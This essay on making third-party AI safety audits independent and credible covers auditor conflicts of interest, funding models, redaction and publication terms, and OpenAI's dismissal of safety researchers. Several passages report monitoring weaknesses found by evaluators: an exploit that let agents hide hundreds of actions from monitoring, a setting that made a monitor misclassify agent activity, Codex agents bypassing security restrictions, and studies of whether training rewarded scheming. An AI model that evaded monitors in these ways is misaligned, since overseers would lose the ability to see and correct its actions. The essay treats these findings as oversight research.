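The best evidence on how to reform such a market comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited during the year, measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

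The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants. They randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had several parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was meant to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- A separate technical team returned to a random sample of the plants and repeated some of the auditors' measurements. These repeats are called back-checks.
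- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

The researchers also measured pollution at some of the plants under the old rules and compared their readings with the auditors'. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, but far fewer of the researchers' did. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just below the limit, because the plant then passes without looking suspiciously clean.

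Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully at the plants covered by the new rules, so they evidently already knew how to measure pollution.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution followed a bell curve, this would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received honest readings.

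A simple model helps to explain why the new rules might have worked. Leave aside conscience and reputation, and suppose that an auditor considers hiding a bad result. Hiding it pays if

q × V > p × F

where V is the value of future work from the client, q is the extra chance of losing that work by being honest, p is the chance that someone discovers the false report, and F is the penalty. Scholl mentions that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of $745,000. If future work is worth $5 million and honesty raises the chance of losing it by 40 percentage points, honesty costs $2 million on average. A fine of $745,000 wouldn't deter such an auditor even if discovery were certain.

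Random assignment and central payment reduce q, because the plant can no longer reward or punish the auditor. Back-checks raise p, and pay for accuracy raises F. The experiment changed all of these for the same plants, so it shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed. The second-year bonus provides only weak evidence of the separate effect of pay, since by then the auditors also had a year's experience of the back-checks.

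If back-checks alone would have been enough, AI developers could go on hiring their own auditors as long as somebody repeated a sample of the tests. If assigning auditors accounted for most of the improvement, back-checks might add cost for little benefit. Testing each reform on a separate group of plants would have helped to show which mattered more, but each group would have been smaller and its results less certain.

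AI audits also differ from pollution audits in ways that make the result harder to transfer. Particulate emissions have a legal limit, and a second team can measure them again at the same chimney. A second team could also repeat a test of a model's safeguards, but two honest teams may disagree about whether a training run rewarded deception. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, while there are only a few frontier developers. Most importantly, the plants cut their pollution under a regulator that could punish them, and an honest AI audit might change very little if nobody acts on it.

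### Conflicts among today's AI auditors

No outside body assigns auditors to OpenAI or Anthropic, so the auditors' own rules matter a lot. METR doesn't accept payment for assessing the risks of frontier AI, but it accepts free access to models and tokens from developers. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also said that it takes no other payment from these companies or their employees.

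METR doesn't accept payment from the companies for this work, but it still has reason to fear losing access. As a non-profit, it also has to find donors, who may have their own opinions about AI. Relying on donors still seems better than charging the companies, because a donor usually has less to gain from a particular finding than the company it concerns. But it would be hard to fund yearly audits of a whole industry through donations.

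Apollo Research takes the opposite view on payment and generally asks for a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to grow into an established industry in which people are properly paid (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company don't work on its evaluation, and Apollo turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

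These are good rules, though they don't mention former employers or future jobs. Apollo may also be reviewing its own earlier work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes how Apollo helped stress-test OpenAI's training against scheming, and Apollo will now examine whether OpenAI's training encouraged subversion. The earlier work taught Apollo more about the subject, but it may be slow to notice a flaw it missed then. A reviewer who had no part in that work should check this part of the report. Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and selling it to a company whose monitors Apollo was assessing would create a conflict like Andersen's.

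*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI, which starts in early December 2026. Under these terms, neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment, although OpenAI provides computing power, devices and a temporary workspace. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It has editorial control of its report, subject to limits on confidential material.

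Each member of the Transluce team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones objects to the company's power over who assesses it. Some screening is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but a company could also use it to keep out critics. It would help if OpenAI had to give a reason for each refusal and the assessor could publish the number of refusals. The two organisations also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. This is good for the quality of the work, but Transluce could lose that later assessment if it displeases OpenAI.

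OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols for the whole programme. A cooling-off period's effect depends on its length and on whether it covers both moves from OpenAI to the assessor and moves from the assessor to OpenAI. If it only stopped recent OpenAI employees from joining an assessment, an assessor could still accept a job at OpenAI the day after signing a favourable report.

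Goodfire raises a different problem, because it mainly helps OpenAI's researchers. If it helps repair a training run and later assesses whether the run was sound, it will be judging its own work. thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, though its shareholders would still benefit from OpenAI's good opinion. Goodfire's work could make the models safer, but it should not count as an audit.

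Anthropic has a similar problem with Accenture, the consulting firm that owns Faculty. NPR reports that Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, under which it encourages companies to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. A damning safety report on Anthropic would make those tools harder for Accenture to sell. When NPR asked about this, Anthropic didn't respond and Accenture pointed to press releases that didn't address the conflict.

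The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, SecureBio and five other organisations founded in December 2025, has tried to set minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. Under its standard, AEF-1, payment can't depend on the results, and evaluators choose their own methods. They also disclose the scope of the work, any limits on access and publication, and possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

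AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI agreed to five for its Astra model, and that SecureBio ended up with four and had to test less than planned. The disclosure lets readers take those limits into account when judging the result, but the standard didn't secure SecureBio more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and that changing this would take laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

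### Who should choose, pay and supervise auditors

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the audited company. In November, OpenAI still chose its own assessors and agreed different terms with each. The main reform proposals address different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it would change | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
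| A fund that developers pay into | Who pays, and who selects if the fund does that too | Developers may threaten to stop contributing |
| Public funding | Who pays | Political pressure and budget cuts |
| Assigned auditors | Who selects | The need for several qualified auditors without ties to the company |
| Accreditation | The minimum level of skill and conduct | The company's choice among accredited firms |
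| An oversight body | The chance of discovering a bad audit, and the penalty for it | The company's power to hire and pay |
| Licensed private verifiers | Who may certify a developer, and against what goals | Competition for developers' business |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, based on the spending levels they give of $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors could report attempts to interfere with their work through a protected channel.

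They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, which would be quick but would initially leave the audited companies in charge. A company could also leave a voluntary fund after a report it disliked, which a compulsory levy would prevent. Governments could use general taxation instead, but auditors might then hesitate to criticise a developer that ministers were trying to attract.

Insurers could also pay for audits. They lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they want audits to be accurate. Koivula and Tlaie describe a precedent from Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. But an insurer cares only about the losses it covers. If a disaster caused $50 billion of damage and the policy paid out at most $500 million,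 the insurer would bear 1% of the loss. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect insurance to work better for everyday failures of AI products than for the uncertain dangers of developing frontier models.

Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate after a set period, as listed companies in the UK must change their auditors. Rotation conflicts with the case for embedded assessors, who become more useful as they learn how the company works. One compromise could be to replace a third of the team each year, which would keep some assessors who know the company's systems while bringing in others who have not yet formed friendships with its staff.

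Accreditation would at least keep out incompetent firms. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades of accreditation, with special qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, all of which a firm could lose. Accreditation alone does not address conflicts of interest. The rating agencies also had official recognition, and they still gave the banks the ratings they wanted.

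The most thorough supervision would come from a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US created after Enron to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues imagine a non-profit that could pay staff more than a government agency does and whose standards would need government approval. It could accredit auditors, inspect their work and fine them. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, like a Gujarat back-check. To prevent capture, they want many board members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and they suggest that several governments share the power to appoint and remove them.

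In the simple model, such a body would raise p and F but not change q, because companies could still hire and dismiss their auditors. American financial auditing works this way today. An AI version would do better to also control which auditors are assigned to which companies, so that auditors lose less by being honest.

### The case for licensed verifiers, and against them

Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposes a more market-based system. As Scholl describes it, the government would set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license private bodies called independent verification organisations. A developer that joined the scheme would have to get a certificate from one of them and in return would gain partial protection from some lawsuits. A verifier that failed to ensure the required outcomes could lose its licence. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues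 that this would "insulate the facts" of AI testing from political decisions about what to do with them.

Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic made a similar proposal in 2023, in *Regulatory Markets*. They argue that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies left to regulate themselves don't answer to the public. They would have governments set the goals and require companies to buy regulation from licensed private regulators, which would compete to find the best methods. These regulators could also impose meaningful penalties. Scholl complains that Fathom's verifiers could do little to a developer except withdraw and lose their own income.

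Private regulation is attractive because firms might avoid the trouble public agencies have keeping up with the technology and recruiting specialists. A verifier that invented a better test for sabotage could start using it the next month. Clark works for a company that these private regulators would supervise, which is a reason to examine the details but doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

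Scholl thinks that if developers choose their verifier, each verifier will do the minimum that the government requires and compete on speed and price. The threat of losing a licence may not deter them, because the consequences of poor work can take years to appear. For the rating agencies it took about a decade, and an agency that had kept stricter standards would have lost its market share long before then. Customers can't be relied on to demand strict checks either. Unlike a person buying a building, who doesn't want it to burn down, a company buying an AI system may not bear most of the harm it could do, and may prefer a product with more features.

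Scholl argues that assigning verifiers at random, the obvious remedy, would destroy the competition that was supposed to improve their methods. A verifier that gets the same work however well it performs has little reason to develop better methods.

Verifiers could compete for the regulator's approval instead of the developers'. To compare them, the regulator could have a second team repeat some of the audits, or plant known flaws in test systems. If one verifier found 16 of 20 flaws and another found 10, the regulator could give them 62% and 38% of the next year's assignments, while still drawing at random which developers each one audits. The developers would have no influence over the result, and the verifiers would have a strong reason to improve. A verifier that did bad work would lose assignments within a year, instead of facing consequences only after a disaster.

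This answers much of Scholl's objection, at least for things that a second team can measure. It works less well for rare catastrophes, because nobody can score a verifier on dangers that haven't occurred and that no one has thought to plant. It also changes the proposal substantially, because developers would lose the right to choose their verifier. They might not join a voluntary scheme on those terms, so it would probably have to be compulsory, as Hadfield and Clark's is.

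Protection from lawsuits is the hardest part to defend. If certification is easy to get, a developer could gain immunity through a shallow audit, and people harmed by its product would be worse off than with no scheme. Brundage and colleagues warn against this and would limit any protection to narrow cases, such as when a customer deliberately misuses the product in a way the developer couldn't plausibly have prevented.

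Scholl also doubts that facts can be kept apart from politics, and points out that vaccines are still a political subject even though they are safe. He is probably right, but a public agency or a PCAOB for AI would face the same problem, so it is not a reason to prefer them to private verifiers.

### The shortage of experts without industry ties

All of these remedies need people who understand frontier models and are independent of the companies that build them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20, while the UK's AISI had more than 100 technical staff. If Apollo hasn't grown since then, the six people it is sending to OpenAI are at least 30% of its staff.

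Strict rules on past employment would shrink this pool further, by an amount that depends on how they are written. Suppose 300 people are qualified to audit, and 100 of them worked for one of five frontier developers in the past two years, 20 at each. Excluding all recent employees from every audit would leave 200 people, while excluding them only from audits of their former employer would leave 280 for each company. The narrower rule is better for now, provided that former employees sell or disclose their shares, since an auditor who used to work for a rival may also have reasons to be harsh.

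Brundage and colleagues would let people who recently worked for the audited company serve as subcontractors on a specific technical question, under a lead auditor without such ties. For example, a former engineer could explain where the company stores its training records, and others would judge what the records show. The lead auditor must actually be in charge of the audit, which is another reason to require a signature.

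Universities have many more people with the right technical skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students and other academics to take part in audits, which would give them extra income and experience. Some of them will hope to work for a developer later, so they need the same rules on disclosure and cooling-off as other auditors. Accounting firms could supply people who know how to run an audit and manage conflicts of interest, while AI specialists design the tests. A government that makes audits compulsory should also check how many audits the available auditors can do properly, because if demand grows faster than the supply of competent people, the extra work will go to the firms most willing to do careless audits.

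## Protecting sensitive information while publishing findings

Even a competent, independent and well-informed auditor is no use to the public if nobody outside the company may read the findings. But some of what auditors see should stay secret. Anyone could use the answers if the hypothetical company's auditor published the 60 conversations in which testers got past the safeguards, while publishing nothing would let the company keep advertising its 99% refusal rate.

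### What could cause harm, and to whom

| Information | Harm if it got out | Main protection | What the public can still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | Rivals copy the company's work | Auditors read them on company devices and take no copies | Whether the training rewarded bad behaviour |
| Model weights | Thieves run the model without its safeguards | Auditors test the model on the company's own machines | Test results, and how well the company guards the files |
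| Dangerous biological or cyber detail | Someone uses it in an attack | Only named specialists see it, and nobody publishes it | How many tests failed, how badly, and how the testers chose them |
| Unfixed weaknesses | Attackers exploit them before the company repairs them | Delayed publication | That a weakness exists, and later what it was |
| Personal data | Customers or staff lose their privacy | The company's computers run the auditor's analysis and release only totals | Totals and rates |
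| Legally privileged material, such as a lawyer's advice | The company may lose its right to keep the advice out of court | The auditor works from the underlying facts | The facts, and that the auditor didn't see the advice |

A leaked trade secret mainly hurts the company, while leaked instructions for a weapon could hurt anyone. An auditor should therefore readily withhold such instructions, but be more reluctant to withhold safety evidence on the grounds that it might interest a rival.

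Trade secrets are the hardest information to protect, because auditors can't unlearn them. Charnock and colleagues point out that people who work on site pick up both facts and know-how, such as the way engineers approach a security problem. According to CNA, AI companies worry that evaluators could take such knowledge to rivals. A cooling-off period can also restrict auditors from taking jobs at competitors. Under a strict enough rule, auditors might be less of a risk than the company's own engineers, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

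Personal data is easier to protect, because an auditor seldom needs to know who said what. Researchers who study medical records often run their analysis inside a secure system, and staff screen the results before releasing them. An auditor could use the same method to learn what share of customers' harmful requests were direct questions like those in the company's test. If the share were 5%, the test would look very unrealistic, and the auditor could report this without removing any customer's conversation from the system. Staff would still have to check for totals so small that they identify someone.

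Auditors also have sensitive information of their own to protect. ISED advises evaluators to keep part of any set of test questions private, because developers may train later models on whatever becomes public. The hypothetical company needs the 60 successful conversations to fix the problem, but it doesn't need the requests the auditor is saving for the retest.

### Letting auditors look without letting material leave

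METR and Redwood Research's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system used escorts and company devices, precautions similar to those in patent lawsuits. When a case depends on source code, the other side's experts read it on secured computers at a lawyer's office. They take no copies, and someone logs every inspection.

Auditors can also limit how many people see the material. 4o4 AI reports that Anthropic received all 26 pages of METR's report on its three weeks inside the company, while some of METR's staff received a redacted version. This is good security, but it leaves fewer colleagues to catch a mistake. It also makes it harder to follow a recommendation from Charnock and colleagues, who want staff who don't work on site to review the findings from time to time, in case those on site have become too friendly with the developer. Those reviewers can't do much if the evidence has been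 redacted.

A neutral third party can hold the auditors' notes so that the auditor can't leak them and the company can't alter them. Companies may also log what auditors do on their systems to help detect misuse. Managers could use the same logs to see which files an auditor opened right after talking to a particular engineer, so only the security team should be able to read them.

Most outside work also takes place under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), whose terms affect how much the public learns. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it signed a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. OpenAI also had to approve an earlier post (METR, 2025), for which METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether criminals could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, for dangerous uses. METR sent 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety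 Advisory Group. To its credit, METR disclosed the arrangement at the top of both posts. Lawyers may be able to spot trade secrets, but a communications team shouldn't have a veto, because its job is to protect the company's reputation.

An NDA works better if it lists the kinds of information it covers and leaves everything else unrestricted. Evaluators differ on whether secrecy or openness should be the default. Apollo Research gives each new project its highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to lower it has to justify the change. ISED starts from maximum transparency and asks evaluators to justify what they withhold. Apollo's rule makes sense for research that might turn out to be dangerous, but ISED's is better for an audit report, because its purpose is to inform outsiders.

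### From discovery to publication

An auditor who finds a dangerous weakness should tell the company at once instead of saving it for the report. METR found a bug at Anthropic that left some AI agents' activity unmonitored, and the company fixed it within 24 hours.

The company checks the draft for factual errors by a fixed date. Suppose it objects that five of the 60 answers contained mistakes and would have helped nobody. The auditor asks a biologist, who thinks those five would still have helped. The auditor keeps the figure at 60 and prints the company's objection beside it.

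The company then asks for redactions and gives a reason for each.

| The company wants to remove | Auditor's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 conversations | Agrees | They contain dangerous help |
| How the testers disguised their requests | Agrees, but keeps a general description | Attackers could copy the details |
| The name of the firm that supplies its filters | Agrees | Readers don't need it to judge the result |
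| The figure of 60 out of 200 | Refuses | It is the main finding, and nobody could misuse it |
| A sentence saying that staff skipped harder tests because of the launch date | Refuses | It is embarrassing but not sensitive |

Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the auditor and give the company only a narrow right to redact. They cite a proposal from Anthropic's Dario Amodei under which a developer could remove material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Any bad safety report could cost a company sales, so the contract should limit "commercially sensitive" to information that a rival could use. It would be sensible to let either side withhold weapons-related detail until a government specialist has reviewed it, because nobody can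 recall it after publication.

The unredacted report should go to the senior employee accountable for the company's response. If a serious problem reaches the board, the directors need that version too, because the public one would give them only the information outsiders have. The company should then publish which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out and why it rejects the others, and report on its progress.

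Suppose the hypothetical company says after a month that it has fixed its safeguards. The auditor's testers hold 200 new conversations and succeed in 52. A fall from 60 to 52 could easily be due to chance, so the auditor should treat the problem as unresolved and go to the board. If the board does nothing, the auditor's last option is to go to a government body. Charnock and colleagues suggest doing this only in cases such as a likely breach of the law or an imminent threat to safety, and naming the body and the threshold in the contract. They admit that companies may refuse this term as long as assessments are voluntary.

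Auditors need legal protection for this work. The contract can include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue them for good-faith testing within the agreed scope or for reporting through the agreed channels. It should also preserve their right to report to the authorities as whistleblowers without punishment from the developer or their own employer. It should set out what happens if a court demands the auditor's records. A US federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. The auditor would normally warn the developer and ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential.

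### How long a company should have to fix a weakness

OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments on 22 September 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles would give developers time to fix problems before findings are published and let them request redactions. These provisions make sense because if METR had immediately described how an agent could escape OpenAI's monitoring, another agent might have read the post and tried it.

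If auditors must wait for a company to fix a problem before publishing it, the company can keep the finding secret indefinitely by never fixing the problem. Security researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, and publish when it passes, whether or not the company has acted. AI auditors could do the same but withhold details that would still be dangerous. For example, developers may never fully fix a model's weakness to disguised harmful requests, so the auditor would publish the failure rate on the deadline and keep the disguises secret.

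A 90-day delay can also keep a weakness out of the quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend. An auditor might find a weakness in late March and be unable to describe it until late June. In the April report, the auditor should at least disclose that it is withholding details of one serious, unrepaired weakness, and when the delay ends. If the company releases the model in the meantime, the deadline should be moved earlier, because customers would be running a known risk that nobody had told them about.

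Delays also happen for other reasons. METR and Redwood finished their pilot at OpenAI on 11 August and published 72 days later. METR's reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report came out on 20 October and 5 November, according to METR's *Updates*. These delays are short by the standards of financial auditing, but long for a company that may have changed its models in the meantime.

### What the public report should contain

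*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary of the circumstances of an audit, much as a system card summarises a model. An audit card covers who the auditors are, what they examined, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout the card, auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. ISED similarly asks evaluators to give at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainties and any conflicts of interest.

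For the hypothetical company, the two lists together might produce something like this.

| Subject | What the auditor would write |
|---|---|
| Auditors | Two people with long experience of attacking AI systems, and a biologist |
| Purpose and scope | Whether the safeguards stop a determined attacker; no other risks examined |
| Model | The version customers received, with all its filters on |
| Method | 200 conversations over 40 hours, with requests rephrased, split up or disguised |
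| Access | The customer version, test logs and committee minutes; no training records |
| Selection and payment | Chosen by the company, for a fixed fee |
| Result | 60 successes, or 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 37% |
| Review | A second biologist checked 20 of the 60 answers |
| Redactions | The conversations and the disguises; neither changes the conclusions |
| Expiry | When the model or its filters change |

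ISED wants almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval, the range where the result would probably fall if someone repeated the test with similar questions. Here the testers were trying hard to get past the safeguards, so the interval describes what similar testers might achieve, not how often ordinary customers get past them.

Real reports often leave out much of this. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, giving each subject 0 if the report left it out, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. Scope averaged 1.25 and procedures 1.15, but access and resources averaged 0.35, and how auditors were chosen and paid averaged only 0.15. Seventeen reports scored 0 on auditor selection and payment, including all seven from Apollo Research, METR and AISI. Most of the others came from developers describing their own models, for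 whom how they chose an auditor is less relevant. Twelve reports described the auditors' expertise, but only three described their background.

The scores measured how much a report disclosed, not how good the work was. A report that nobody had reviewed would get full marks for review if it disclosed this and gave the reason. This is fair, since a reader who knows about a weakness can allow for it. Practice has improved since then, as METR's notes on its independence show.

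### The terms auditors have accepted

OpenAI has agreed to very different terms for publication, sometimes within the same few weeks.

| Work | What OpenAI could do | What the outsiders could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approve or reject the whole post | That OpenAI had to approve it |
| METR and Redwood's Hugging Face investigation, summer 2026 | Remove anything non-public, except an agreed description of the scope and terms | Whether anything important to the conclusions was missing |
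| METR and Redwood's review of monitoring, July to August 2026 | Remove sensitive information from a broad summary | Nothing about the redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
| Apollo Research's assessment, agreed November 2026 | Request the removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect the conclusions |

In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI had a very broad right to redact, but METR could tell readers whether the redactions had removed important information. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes the statement at the top of METR's post that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR also published without first seeing OpenAI's own report on the attack, so readers could compare two separately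 written accounts.

METR's report on four AI companies opens with a similar statement. Charnock and colleagues note that METR removed some supporting context from the report without marking each place, so readers know that nothing important is missing but not where the gaps are. Listing the kinds of material removed is more informative, and METR's Lucas Sato did this for its evaluation of GPT-5. The redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background to an interim report. Sato gave this list in a reply on an internet forum, but it reveals nothing sensitive and belongs in the report itself.

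In the monitoring review, METR and Redwood couldn't disclose redactions on their own authority, though they expected more transparency in future. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports them saying that they never intended the pilot to give the public a full picture. The public summary still disclosed that agents could have used one exploit to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and that OpenAI's Codex agents had a potential way around security restrictions that would have let them act with their users' full permissions. Readers couldn't tell whether the 61 pages that went to OpenAI contained anything worse.

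Apollo's terms, as thezvi quotes them, are better because they let Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. But OpenAI may still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion. A report could then conclude that training had rewarded deception but show no examples. That would be much better than publishing nothing, but OpenAI's critics and defenders would have little to go on except how much they trusted Apollo.

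The terms are stricter for anything Apollo learns by talking to staff. Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing rumors as fact. For example, if an engineer says the team ignored a warning, Apollo can publish that if it finds the warning in the logs with no reply. But if she says a manager told her in person to skip a test, there may be no record, and Apollo could then publish the claim only if OpenAI attested to its own misconduct.

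If OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish that fact and explain how it limits the conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often. A false attestation is also a risk for the company, since it could count as a misleading statement about safety under the laws that California enforces.

Some contracts might go further and let the company withdraw before publication. Charnock and colleagues discuss such exit clauses as a way to persuade reluctant developers to take part, but they also want guarantees that developers can't block findings. If auditors found serious problems at three of ten companies and those three withdrew, the public would see only the seven good reports. Requiring the auditor to publish the dates and purpose of every assessment would at least let readers count the missing reports.

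### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Both men linked their dismissal to contact with outsiders. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took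 this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. It denied ever firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that each case involved more than one violation and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

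The three had also written to OpenAI's board and safety committees, asking the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. OpenAI said it agreed. Korbak and Balesni feared that the company would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR, but METR was one of the four organisations that signed agreements in November.

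Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and it may have legal reasons to do so. Either way, an engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't know how to avoid doing it, and the safest course is to tell auditors as little as possible. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the letter also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. He rightly calls the quality of those rules a key early test.

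### What safe contact with staff would require

Written rules on what employees may tell auditors would help everyone, including the company. They could allow employees to discuss anything within the audit's scope, with listed exceptions such as another team's product plans or a customer's name. An employee who was unsure could ask a lawyer outside her line of management. If she made an honest mistake, the company would correct her, and the auditor would delete any record of what it shouldn't have heard.

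Private interviews protect staff only if managers can't work out who said what. If OpenAI approves four researchers for an assessor to interview, and the report contains an awkward fact about their project, all four are obvious suspects. Interviewing 40 people, some chosen at random and some who asked to talk, would protect each of them far better. The auditor should also keep names out of any notes the company can read. Requesting an attestation can also expose a source, because the request reveals what somebody has said. The auditor should look first for a document that supports the claim, and ask the employee before requesting an attestation.

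Employees also need some protection after the interview. A company must be able to dismiss someone who sells its secrets, even if that person has talked to auditors. But before it disciplines anyone over contact with an auditor, a board committee could review the evidence and the auditor could give its account. The next public report could include the number of such cases without naming anyone. In OpenAI's case, a finding by outside directors that the company had good reasons would have been much more credible than the company's own assurance.

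Charnock and colleagues warn that without such protection, staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that the auditor can't see. The auditor would then learn little from full access to a messaging system.

### Whether a redacted report only moves the trust

A sceptic could object that all this effort achieves very little, because the public must now trust the auditor instead of the company and still cannot see the evidence. After its first exercise at Anthropic, METR (2026) reported that none of the weaknesses it found severely undermined the major claims in the company's risk report. Readers without the 26 pages could not check that conclusion.

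Redaction does require trust, but an auditor who doesn't depend on the company for money or future work has much less reason to hide a bad result. Few auditors are that independent yet. The trust also need not be permanent, because withheld details can be published later. METR did this for one of the weaknesses at Anthropic. By changing a single setting, someone could make the monitoring system misclassify an agent's activity, so that it would probably go unmonitored. Once this was published, outside experts could judge for themselves how serious the weakness was.

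Others can also check the auditor's work without making the full report public. A regulator or a second auditor could read the full report and confirm that the public version summarises it fairly and that each redaction is justified. This would take a few days, far less time than repeating the audit. The auditor could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full report on the day it is finished. If a court or the company released the report years later, anyone could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had changed it.

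The objection is strongest where none of this happens, as in the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring. But California is suing OpenAI partly over its claims about monitoring, and could ask the court to order the company to hand over the 61 pages.
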